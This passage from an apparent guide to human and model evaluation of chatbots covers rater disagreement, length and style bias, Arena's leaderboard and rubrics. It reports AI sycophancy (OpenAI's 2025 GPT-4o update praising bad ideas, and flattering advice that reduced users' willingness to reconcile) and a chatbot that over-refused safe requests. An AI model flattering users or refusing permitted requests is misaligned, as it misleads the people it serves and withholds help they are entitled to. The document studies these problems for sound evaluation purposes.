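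How offensive raters find a post can depend more on their beliefs than on their identity. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and answer questions about their attitudes. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.51). Black raters found those posts only slightly more offensive than white raters did (3.85 versus 3.59 on a five-point scale). The two groups' ratings of harmless posts in African American English didn't differ significantly, which the researchers hadn't expected. In a second study, of 571 posts, conservative raters found posts in African American English more offensive than liberal raters did.

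The first study had only five examples of each kind of post, and about 13% of the raters were Black, so it could have missed a modest racial difference. The results still suggest that a racially balanced panel may not be balanced in the attitudes that affect its ratings.

It is also hard to infer much about any one person from group averages, as Xu and Jurgens warn. Researchers disagree about how much demographic data helps to predict individual ratings. An earlier study of the Kumar toxicity data found that demographic data did not help. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, got better predictions from the same data by combining many traits. Their best model had an F1 of 0.65, compared with 0.54 for a model without demographic data.

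The model may have learned some individuals' habits, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that people with the same traits judge alike. A combination of age, race, education, income, politics, religion and sexuality may fit only one or two raters. About two-thirds of the raters in the test data had also contributed to the training data, by the researchers' counts.

### Age and the ranking of chatbots

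Differences between groups can also change which chatbot ranks first. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) of the research recruitment company Prolific compared 28 models using 23,404 participants in the US and UK. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models at once. After at least three exchanges, they picked the better model or called a tie, overall and on four narrower qualities.

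A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the US and tenth in the UK.

Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to rank reliably, so some of these shifts are noise. But the researchers collected similar numbers of comparisons for each group, so noise should have affected age, politics and ethnicity about equally. The larger shift for age is probably real. Younger and older people may have asked the models for different things, however, so the shift could come from the topics rather than from taste. Having both age groups judge the same conversations would test this.

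People aged 55 and over declared a tie in 12.5% of comparisons, compared with 9.7% for those under 35. The tie rate varied far more with the quality being judged, from 10% when raters chose an overall winner to 65% when they judged trust, ethics and safety. Most ordinary conversations probably gave them no evidence of a difference in safety, so an evaluator who wants to compare models on safety needs prompts that test it.

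### A reversal hidden in the average

Suppose 60% of the shop's raters say A's replies are more hostile than B's in 80% of comparisons. The remaining 40% of raters say so in only 30% of comparisons. The pooled share for A is

$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.60$$

The larger group of raters ranks A as more hostile than B by about 241 Elo points, while the smaller group ranks B as more hostile by about 147. Pooling their ratings puts A ahead by about 70 points, which doesn't describe either group.

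The result also depends on who happened to sign up. With equal numbers from both groups, A's share would fall to 55%. If the first group made up less than 40% of the panel, B would be ranked the more hostile chatbot.

Comparing agreement within and between groups can expose the reversal. Two raters from the first group agree 68% of the time, and two from the second agree 58% of the time. Raters from different groups agree only 38% of the time, below the 50% expected from coin tosses. Overall agreement is 52%, which looks like ordinary difficulty in choosing between two similar texts.

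*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses a related measure, the probability that two groups have opposite preferences for the same pair of models. An evaluator could calculate this for every pair, but groups will often differ by chance when two models are close. If 40 people from the shop's second group each make one comparison and 12 choose A, the 95% interval for the share choosing A is about 16% to 44%, so the reversal is clear. If three of only ten people choose A, the result could easily be chance.

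### Whose judgement should count

When groups disagree for good reasons, collecting more ratings won't settle which chatbot is more hostile. The evaluator has to decide whose judgement the score should represent.

Most evaluations combine ratings by majority vote or average. This counts every rater equally, and the errors of careless raters tend to cancel out. But the result depends on who was recruited. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, calculated that the raters behind one large toxicity dataset were 74% white on average. A small group can lose every vote, even on texts about its own members. The majority may also disagree with experts. In the DICES data, experts judged 30% of the conversations unsafe when most raters had called them safe, and only 4% safe when most raters had called them unsafe.

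Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, argue that it may be right to give priority to the people a text targets, who have more at stake and may recognise insults that outsiders miss. But it is hard to decide who those people are and what to do when they disagree. For example, one post in ModelCitizens tells women not to wear a hijab because it is a symbol of oppression. Muslim women who wear one, Muslim women who have stopped and Muslim men could all claim to be the people affected, and they may judge the post very differently.

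Kraus and Kroll would ask the product's intended users, because a tool that blocks or allows the wrong things fails the people who rely on it. To help choose between the workplace chatbot's two filters, they recruited 86 people who resembled its users and excluded six who failed an attention check. However, the people harmed aren't always users. People who enjoy a chatbot's jokes about immigrants may rate them as harmless, and the immigrants may never use it.

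Their study also shows that recruiting the right people doesn't help if they are asked the wrong question. Participants judged whether 50 questions called for a subjective or value-based answer, and alpha was 0.21. They thought most of the questions did, so Kraus and Kroll preferred the stricter filter. But users may think a question calls for an opinion and still want the chatbot to answer it.

Gordon and colleagues propose choosing a jury openly. Their system learns how each rater in a dataset tends to judge, and someone then specifies a jury, such as six men and six women divided equally among four ethnic groups. The system draws 100 juries that fit this description, predicts how their members would rate a new comment, and uses the median jury's verdict. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict. In the shop's example, that would mean reducing the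 first group from 60% to just under 40%.

When online moderators designed 16 juries this way, the juries' verdicts differed from an ordinary classifier's on about 14% of comments, mostly ones on which the original raters had been more divided. The danger is that whoever chooses the jury can choose the result. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge this, warn that a company could blame the jury for its own decisions, and recommend publishing the jury's composition. Someone running a new evaluation can recruit the jury they want and count its actual votes instead of predicting them.

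The remaining option is to publish the full distribution of judgements, as Aroyo and colleagues did. This preserves minority views and lets other people apply their own rules. But the shop still has to decide whether to launch the chatbot, and if it knows only that 40% of raters object, it doesn't know who they are or why they object. In a raw distribution, a random click also counts as much as a considered opinion.

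None of these rules is right for every evaluation. For a shop's chatbot, customers are the natural choice because they use it and would receive any insults. The shop should still check the results separately for groups that such insults often target, and decide before seeing the scores what result in any one group would stop the launch. Otherwise, it will be tempted to choose whichever group supports the decision it prefers.

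### Whom to recruit and what to report

Researchers recruiting raters should start with the traits most likely to affect the judgement being made. For toxicity, these may include religion and experience of harassment as well as age and ethnicity. In their larger study of posts, Sap and colleagues used a single question for each attitude, which adds little to a survey's length. A pilot study can show which traits are worth keeping.

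The size of the panel depends on the smallest group the evaluator wants to describe. To estimate a group's preference to within 10 percentage points, the evaluator needs nearly 100 independent judgements from that group. In a national sample of 500 people, a group that makes up 5% of the population would supply only 25 raters. It's better to recruit similar numbers from each group and weight the results by each group's share of the population, as Petrova and colleagues did with census data.

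The number of ratings per text matters too. Kumar and colleagues ran a pilot with ten ratings per comment and checked how many it took for the share of raters calling a comment toxic to come within 10% of its final value. Two ratings were enough for 37% of comments and five for 78%, so they chose five. Those five ratings were part of the final ten, which makes small panels look more reliable than they are. Five ratings are also too few to compare groups of raters on a single comment.

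Readers of the results need the following information to interpret any disagreement:

- the exact question, and how the evaluator chose the texts
- how the evaluator recruited raters, how many took part, and how many ratings each text received
- how many raters the evaluator excluded, for what reasons, and whether the results change when they are included
- percent agreement together with kappa or alpha, and separate figures for obvious and close pairs
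- how often raters contradicted themselves on repeated pairs
- scores for each group with their intervals, and the rule for combining them

Publishing the individual judgements lets other researchers check all of this, but it can expose the raters, whose age, religion, sexuality and income may be enough to identify them even without a name. Evaluators can reduce the risk by merging small categories and telling raters before they start what will become public.

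## Detecting and correcting bias in raters' choices

Measures of agreement can't reveal a bias that all raters share, such as a preference for longer replies. The evaluator has to test for it directly, ideally by varying only the suspected cause and checking whether the raters' choices change.

### Position on the screen

Randomly assigning each chatbot's reply to the left or right stops a preference for the left from favouring one chatbot, but the preference is still worth measuring. If raters pick the left-hand reply in 540 of 1,000 shuffled comparisons, the 95% interval is about 51% to 57%, so the preference is real. Between two equally good chatbots, it gives the one on the left an advantage of about 28 Elo points. A much larger preference would suggest that many raters aren't reading the replies.

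An evaluator checking for position bias has to use the order in which raters saw the responses. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people preferred the second of two responses almost exactly half the time, with the positions randomised. This suggests little position bias if people saw the responses in that order. But shuffling the responses after the ratings are collected also produces an even split, however strongly raters favoured one position.

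In May 2026, Arena had to correct for a preference for the left-hand answer in votes from a trial that began that March. The site turned 10% of ordinary chats into comparisons of two randomly chosen models and counted only the votes that picked a winner. Undecided people who didn't skip may have clicked the first answer. Arena also found that the votes were biased towards models from the same company as the one the person had just been chatting with.

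The second bias could easily affect a smaller study. If chatbot A wrote the first half of a conversation, A's next reply may fit in better than B's, regardless of its quality. The evaluator should have each chatbot write the earlier turns in an equal number of conversations.

### Length and formatting

People tend to choose longer answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built from comparisons that users made during their own chats. An answer 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. The rest were presumably ties.

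Users also favoured answers with more formatting, such as headings and lists. OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text, rose from ninth place to fifth when Scale AI adjusted for formatting alone. Users preferred answers that took longer to load as well. Scale AI suggests that people may take a wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern.

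These findings agree with older ones. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) that raters preferred longer answers until the answers became repetitive. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) and *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, analyzed Arena's votes eight months apart and reported almost the same results. The later analysis also took emojis and tone into account.

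| Feature | Effect in August 2024 | Effect in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 |

The effects are in log-odds, and the features share a common scale so that their effects can be compared. If the unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other gains about 43 Elo points from its length, enough to raise its chance of being chosen from 50% to 56%.

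Evaluators should estimate the effects of features such as length and lists together. When LMSYS left length out, the estimated effect of lists was 0.111 instead of 0.031, probably because long answers contain more lists. Most of the apparent effect of lists was therefore due to length.

To check quickly for length bias, the evaluator can sort the comparisons by how much longer one reply is than the other and see whether raters prefer the longer reply more often as the gap grows. To check for formatting bias, the evaluator can show half of the raters the replies as the chatbots wrote them and the other half the same words as plain text. If the ranking differs between the halves by more than chance would explain, formatting is affecting it.

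### Adding length to the Bradley–Terry model

To correct for length, the evaluator adds a term for the length difference to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \lambda z$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the logarithms of the chatbots' strengths, $z$ is the length difference and $\lambda$ is the effect of length. The computer finds the values of $\beta$ and $\lambda$ that best explain the choices. It can then rank the chatbots by $\beta$, which estimates how they would do if their replies were equally long.

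LMSYS measured the difference relative to the total length of the two answers:

$$\frac{L_A - L_B}{L_A + L_B}$$

This is about 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. LMSYS then rescaled these values to get $z$.

Suppose the shop asks raters which of two replies is more helpful, and A wins 60% of its comparisons with B. The log-odds of A winning are $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.405$. But A's replies are longer, with $z = 1.6$ in every comparison, and the effect of length across all the shop's chatbots is $\lambda = 0.25$. Length accounts for $0.25 \times 1.6 = 0.4$ of the log-odds, which leaves A with an advantage of 0.005. If the replies were equally long, A's expected win rate would be about 50.1%, and its lead would be one Elo point instead of 70.

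If the standard error of $\lambda$ is 0.05, A's expected share at equal length could be anywhere from about 46% to 54%, even before allowing for chance in the 60%. If the shop had tested only A and B, with A longer by the same amount every time, it could not have done the calculation, because it could not have separated the effect of A's quality from that of its length. It would have needed some comparisons in which A's reply was shorter, or comparisons among other chatbots.

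Correcting for bias can change a ranking substantially. In LMSYS's 2024 analysis, adjusting for length and formatting moved the small model Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. On Scale AI's leaderboard, adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth.

An evaluator can't assume that style will affect votes the same way it did in someone else's study. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes differently when models answered using web search. It went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model for its search leaderboard while it investigated.

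### What if the longer answers are better?

A longer reply may win because it contains something the customer needs, such as the address for returns. The length term would then subtract real quality from A's score. LMSYS acknowledges this problem. A step-by-step explanation, for example, can make an answer both longer and better, and researchers can't tell from people's ordinary choices whether they were responding to the length or the quality.

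Editing the replies can show whether raters prefer A's because they are longer. The shop could have someone shorten A's replies to about the length of B's by removing only repetition and empty phrases, and have a second person confirm that no information is missing. New raters then compare the shortened replies with B's. If A still wins about 60% of the comparisons, its lead didn't depend on the extra words. If A falls to 50%, the earlier raters favored A for words that gave the customer no information.

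The reverse experiment is to pad B's replies with sentences that add nothing and have raters compare them with the originals. If raters prefer the padded version 57% of the time, padding raises the log-odds of being preferred by 0.28. If the padding is about as long as the usual difference in length between A's and B's replies, this suggests that roughly 0.28 of the 0.4 was bias. For the other 0.12, raters might have been rewarding useful detail.

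Sometimes the editor finds nothing to cut because all the extra text is informative. The evaluator can then have specialists count the correct and relevant points in each reply, and add the difference between the counts to the model. If the effect of length disappears, raters were choosing longer replies for their content, and the shop shouldn't correct for length.

Whether to correct for length depends on the quality being rated. A longer answer may really be fairer in a study of slant, because it has room for both sides, but in a study of hostility it may contain more insults. Evaluators should therefore publish the scores with and without the correction and explain why they consider one the better measure.

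### Confident tone

Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They gave five language models hidden instructions to answer authoritatively, to answer hesitantly, or to change how complex their language was, and also collected answers without these instructions. Paid raters then checked the answers for errors. The researchers checked a sample themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

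| Tone | Answers with factual errors, according to raters | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters reported the fewest errors in the confident answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' percentages are rough, since they seem to come from only about 50 to 60 answers per tone, and the researchers knew what they were testing. But raters missed so many errors in the confident answers that neither weakness is likely to explain the whole gap.

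The instructions told raters to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. Raters earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, and median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes checking two answers for several kinds of error. For someone with so little time, tone may be the quickest clue to whether an answer is right.

Raters also let their overall impression affect their judgement of the facts. In another part of the study, Hosking and colleagues showed raters an answer to a different question. They marked it as containing more factual errors, even though being irrelevant didn't make it less accurate.

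The models in that experiment are now old, but newer research has found similar results. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers when they read the models' standard explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

An evaluator can measure how much a confident tone hides errors by planting some. A shop, for example, could take 50 correct customer-service replies and insert one mistake in each, such as a refund deadline of 30 days when the policy allows 14. It then writes a confident and a hesitant version of each reply and shows every rater one of the two at random, along with the policy. If raters catch 60% of the mistakes in hesitant replies and 40% in confident ones, the confident tone is making them miss errors.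 A statistical correction helps little here because it can't recover mistakes that nobody noticed, so it's better to have someone check the facts separately.

In Arena's votes, answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time, according to Chen and colleagues. But when they estimated all the effects together, the most positive category had only about an eighth of the effect of length. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% to 46%, perhaps because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. A tone that wins votes for one kind of request may lose them for another, so the evaluator needs to check its effect on the kind of messages the shop receives.

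### Agreement with the rater's own views

People tend to prefer answers that agree with them. In the slant study, respondents rated answers that favoured their own side higher in quality than their opponents did. Hosking and colleagues cite 2023 research in which training models to satisfy human preferences sometimes led them to give flattering answers instead of truthful ones.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found the same preference for flattering answers when people asked for personal advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated the answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use the chatbot again.

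To check whether raters' opinions bias their choices, the evaluator can ask raters for their views on the topic and compare how each side judges the same pair of texts. Suppose two answers about rent control are equally accurate, but one is more favourable to it. If 65% of supporters and 40% of opponents call the favourable answer more accurate, their opinions are affecting a judgement of fact. Giving the two groups equal weight produces an average of 52.5%, but this removes the bias only if the groups are biased by the same amount in opposite directions, which the evaluator cannot tell from these figures. If raters were judging hostility instead, the same gap might reflect a difference in what the two groups find hostile.

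It also helps if the rater isn't the person who asked the question. Someone who has just described a quarrel with a sister has a stake in being told that the sister was wrong. A stranger reading the same conversation has less reason to prefer that answer.

OpenAI learned in 2025 how misleading users' approval can be. On April 25 it updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had at the time, and the new version began to praise bad ideas and encourage people's doubts and anger. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later. Its account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, describes how it had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check.

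Before OpenAI released the update, automatic evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery and went ahead. A larger trial wouldn't have helped, because the users' approval was real and OpenAI mistook it for a sign that the answers were good. Asking a panel of people which version was more flattering could have revealed the problem.

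### Dialect

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined several widely used collections of rated tweets and found that features of African American English were associated with higher toxicity ratings. Tweets in that dialect were up to twice as likely as others to be labeled offensive by models trained on these ratings. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five collections of tweets and found racial bias in all five.

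A correlation between dialect and offensiveness ratings in a collection of tweets can have causes other than rater bias, since people who write in different dialects may also write about different things. A 2019 experiment by Sap and colleagues is more convincing because raters judged tweets in the same dialect under different instructions. Raters who were told a tweet's dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive.

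That shows the information changed people's ratings, but not that it made them more accurate. Some raters may have realised that a phrase they had taken for an insult was ordinary speech, while others may have become reluctant to criticise anything in the dialect. To tell these apart, an evaluator can include some messages that speakers of the dialect consider abusive. If raters who know the dialect become more lenient about those too, reluctance is part of the explanation.

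Later results are mixed. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, conservative raters found posts in the dialect more offensive than liberal raters did, while DeepMind's small panel saw no clear difference between dialects. Both studies are from 2021, and neither measured how dialect affects comparisons of current chatbots' replies.

An evaluator can test whether dialect affects raters' judgments by having a fluent speaker rewrite 100 messages in African American English without changing their meaning, then showing each rater only one version of each message. For a shop's chatbot, varying the customer's message is more important than varying the chatbot's reply, because raters who mistake a customer's dialect for aggression may excuse a curt reply that they would otherwise have called hostile.

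### Arena's leaderboard

Many of these problems occur together at Arena, which began as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types any request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the rankings. The site now has leaderboards for areas including text, programming, images and video. It also sells evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that this business had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026.

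Before calculating scores, Arena limits how often very common prompts can count, a filter that was removing around 10% of votes in July 2025. It also discards conversations in which users try to make a model reveal its name, and since September 2025 it has removed voters with statistically unusual patterns. These filters catch cheating and carelessness but not preferences that ordinary voters share, so Arena also includes style in its Bradley–Terry model.

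*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticized Arena for allowing some companies to test several unreleased versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. The paper names Meta, Google and Amazon as the main beneficiaries. In its simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed this figure because it depended on the critics' assumption about how much the versions would vary. It estimated that a company would gain about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the advantage would disappear as new votes came in. It added that LMArena's testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every company.

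The two figures are far apart mostly because they describe different situations. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. The luckiest of 50 equally good versions would then score about 14 points too high on average, which is close to LMArena's estimate. For the best of ten versions to score 100 points above the average, the versions' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points. That is far more than chance would produce, so the versions would have to differ in how well they please voters.

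Collecting new votes corrects for a model that scored well by luck, but not for one that is good at pleasing voters. LMArena argued that any sizeable gain must come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best version is useful. That is true if voters reward accuracy and helpfulness. But if they also reward length and cheerfulness, a company that tests many versions and keeps the winner may be choosing the one whose answers are longest and most cheerful.

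In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on LMArena's leaderboard, but Meta released a different version to the public. Simon Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of its comparisons so that people could see what voters had liked. TechCrunch reported that the public version came 32nd when LMArena added it. Chen and colleagues later found that the experimental version did worse when they adjusted for style and tone.

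Arena has since tightened its rules, though its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still lets companies test several versions privately. If a score comes from votes cast before the model's release, Arena marks it as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company that wants a score published before the release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. This should prevent another case like Llama 4, but companies can still choose the version voters like best.

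Smaller evaluations have the same problem. If the shop tries ten sets of instructions for its chatbot and keeps the one raters like best, it should measure the winner again with new raters and new customer messages. The first score will be too high because the winner was chosen partly by luck. The shop should also check how much longer the winner's replies are than the others'.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

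All of these corrections assume that a person made the choice. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of the Amazon Mechanical Turk workers they paid to summarise medical abstracts had used a language model. A follow-up study, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, estimated the share at about 30%. Asking workers not to use language models and making it harder to do so, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half.

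In a survey on Prolific, another recruitment site, 34% of participants admitted using a language model to help answer open-ended questions (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025, *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*). The true share could be higher, since some people won't admit it. But all three studies involved writing, where a chatbot saves a lot of effort. Choosing between two replies takes little work, so fewer raters may use a chatbot for it, unless the replies are long or the rater has automated the whole job.

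It is now practical for raters to automate their work entirely. The AI agent that Westwood built to complete surveys passed 99.8% of attention checks, though this result doesn't show how many paid raters use such agents.

Careless clicks pull a result towards 50%, but a chatbot has preferences of its own. If people are evenly split between A and B, but 30% of the answers come from a chatbot that picks A 90% of the time, A's share becomes

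$$0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.62$$

The raters will also seem to agree more than they really do, because many of them are asking the same chatbot.

To detect AI use in writing, Veselovsky and colleagues recorded keystrokes, which show whether someone typed or pasted an answer, and trained a classifier to recognise machine-written summaries. Raters who only click on their choices produce neither kind of evidence. Asking them to explain a few choices in their own words provides some, though they can retype a chatbot's explanation.

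Another option is to compare each rater's choices with those of popular chatbots. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* found that three language models agreed with people about 70% of the time and with one another about 80%, so a rater who matches one chatbot on 95 of 100 pairs is suspicious. The test is much weaker with only 18 pairs. An honest rater with a 70% chance of matching on each pair would match on at least 17 of the 18 about 1.4% of the time, so about 14 of 1,000 honest raters would look like cheats.

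For that reason, the evaluator shouldn't exclude anyone on this evidence alone. A rater who types explanations at a normal speed and takes longer over longer replies probably just agrees with the chatbot. If many raters look suspicious, the shop could repeat part of the study in person and see whether the ranking holds.

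## Adding written rubrics and model judges

Evaluators sometimes replace human raters with a language model, known as a model judge. It can compare thousands of replies overnight, and using it spares people the distress of reading abuse. Evaluators can also rely less on human ranking by writing a rubric, a list of criteria to check each reply against. Often, people write the rubric and a model applies it.

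### Breaking a quality into yes-or-no questions

To measure hostility, the shop might ask four questions about each reply. Does it insult the customer? Does it blame the customer? Does it point out that the customer has asked before? Does it refuse help without giving a reason? "As we have told you twice, it will arrive when it arrives" gets one yes, and the apology with the postage refund gets none. The rubric therefore correctly ranks the first reply as more hostile.

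OpenAI developed a method of this kind for training models, partly because of problems with human labels. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) explain that raters given vague instructions may rely on their personal biases. When ranking replies to users who had mentioned self-harm, some raters favoured replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help users in other countries.

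The researchers replaced the overall judgement with simple statements, such as that a reply contains a short apology or that it criticises the user's morals. A language model estimated the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement was true of a reply. The reply's score was then

$$\sum_i w_i\phi_i$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of statement $i$. Written rules defined which combinations were better. For a dangerous request, a polite refusal ranked above a judgmental one, and both ranked above an answer that complied. A computer chose the weights so that the scores, added to a separate score for helpfulness, reproduced this order.

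The method depends on a model that can answer the yes-or-no questions correctly. Mu and colleagues labelled 518 replies by hand and tested models of four sizes on them. The largest was right 94% of the time on average and the smallest 44%, which is worse than random guessing. The 94% may be slightly too high, because the researchers had used the same replies to refine the model's instructions.

A chatbot trained with these rules wrongly refused 3% of safe requests, compared with 15% for one trained on ratings from experienced annotators. However, 2.7% of the rule-trained chatbot's answers contained forbidden content, while none of the other chatbot's did.

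The second chatbot's caution had another cause besides inconsistent labels. The annotators' data contained too few examples of unnecessary refusals with low ratings, so an earlier version had refused every safe request in the test. A rubric doesn't prevent such a gap by itself, but it makes the missing examples easy to generate.

### OpenAI's test of political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published that October, applies a rubric to a quality that people find much harder to define. It divides political bias into five faults:

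- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's political view with charged language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side of an issue more fully than the other without being asked to
- refusing a political question without a good reason

The test has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. Their wording ranges from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, graded each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased.

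OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than their predecessors. The worst scores for the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Bias was more common in answers to charged questions, especially liberal ones, and usually took the form of personal opinions, one-sided coverage or amplification. A developer can act on these specific findings more easily than on a low ranking.

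A score of 0.138 can be reconciled with the slant study, in which people thought o3 favoured Democrats on 27 of 30 topics, because people in that study could report any slant they noticed, while the rubric measures how badly an answer breaks particular rules. It is also unclear what score an unbiased answer would get, since even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above 0.

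OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If one in 1,000 were about politics, nearly a tenth of those could be biased and the estimate would still be correct.

### What a rubric gains and what it leaves out

A rubric shows why a reply scored low, and anyone who doubts the score can read the reply and check each answer on the rubric. The criteria also stay the same when the raters change. If the shop decides that blaming the customer matters more than it thought, it can change one weight and recalculate every score. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* also cites easy updating as an advantage over human ratings, which can become outdated when a policy changes.

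The main weakness of a rubric is that it covers only what its writers thought of. On the shop's rubric, "What a thrilling parcel this must be" gets the same score as the apology because it doesn't insult or blame anyone, mention an earlier question or refuse anything, although any reader would notice the sarcasm. Similarly, none of OpenAI's five faults clearly covers answering a neutral question about the minimum wage by talking about "a raise for working families".

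*Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much a short rubric can miss. The researchers had GPT-4o score transcripts of American television news from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative) and explain each score. From the explanations they drew up eight yes-or-no features, such as blaming Democrats or using inflammatory language. Together these features accounted for 73% of the variation in the scores, leaving 27% unexplained.

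The eight features left 27% of the variation in scores unexplained. Some of that is probably noise, because a neural network that used the whole transcript explained only 80% of the variation. But GPT-4o supplied both the scores and the features, so the features might explain less of the variation in human judgements.

Evaluators can look for missing criteria by having people compare a few hundred pairs of texts, then reading the pairs that the rubric ranks in the opposite order. If several of those involve sarcasm, the rubric needs a question about sarcasm. For some qualities, the list of criteria never becomes complete. OpenAI says that rules are hard to apply to subjective tasks such as writing a good essay, and recommends combining them with human feedback.

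### Whether model judges agree with people

A model judge can also compare texts without a rubric, as human raters do. Recent studies of political text have produced conflicting results on how well this works.

Dutta and colleagues compared GPT-4o's slant scores with those of three trained research assistants. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, averaged 0.87 between the model and an assistant and 0.88 between two assistants. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), Fu, Meng and colleagues used a panel of three models to score chatbots' replies to users who had revealed their political identity and opinions. The panel's average scores correlated at only 0.63 with the average ratings of three volunteers. In the slant study, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that language models were poor at predicting whether people would see another model's answer as biased.

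| | Television news | Political replies | Slant study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 250 transcripts of about 800 words | 100 replies of up to 200 words | Answers to 30 political questions |
| People | Three trained research assistants | Three volunteers from the researchers' lab | 10,007 Americans |
| Model's task | Score the slant | Score the slant | Predict whether people would see bias |
| Agreement between people | Kappa 0.88 | Not reported | Differed by party |
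| Agreement with the model | Kappa 0.87, correlation 0.92 | Correlation 0.63 | Poor |

The figures to compare between the first two studies are 0.92 and 0.63, since kappa and correlation are different measures. The quality of the judges probably doesn't explain the gap. GPT-4o is older than the models on the panel, and four other models agreed with the research assistants about as well as GPT-4o did.

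The type of text probably affects agreement. A five-minute stretch of cable news may contain several attacks on named politicians, while a short chatbot reply gives both people and models less evidence to judge. But agreement also varied among television transcripts. When Dutta and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores with labels from an earlier study of television news, the correlation was 0.80 instead of 0.92. Those labels had only three categories, which would lower the correlation somewhat, and different people had assigned them.

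Training the raters could make a large difference too. The research assistants knew the subject and agreed closely. The volunteers worked from a short instruction and three examples, and they were judging American politics from a lab in Taiwan. Fu and colleagues don't report how well they agreed with one another, which makes the 0.63 hard to interpret. If any two volunteers' ratings had a correlation of 0.18, the average of all three would have a reliability of 0.40 by the Spearman–Brown formula. Even a perfect judge would then reach a correlation of only

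$$\sqrt{0.40} \approx 0.63$$

If the volunteers' ratings correlated at 0.7 with one another, a perfect judge could reach 0.94, and the panel's 0.63 would be poor.

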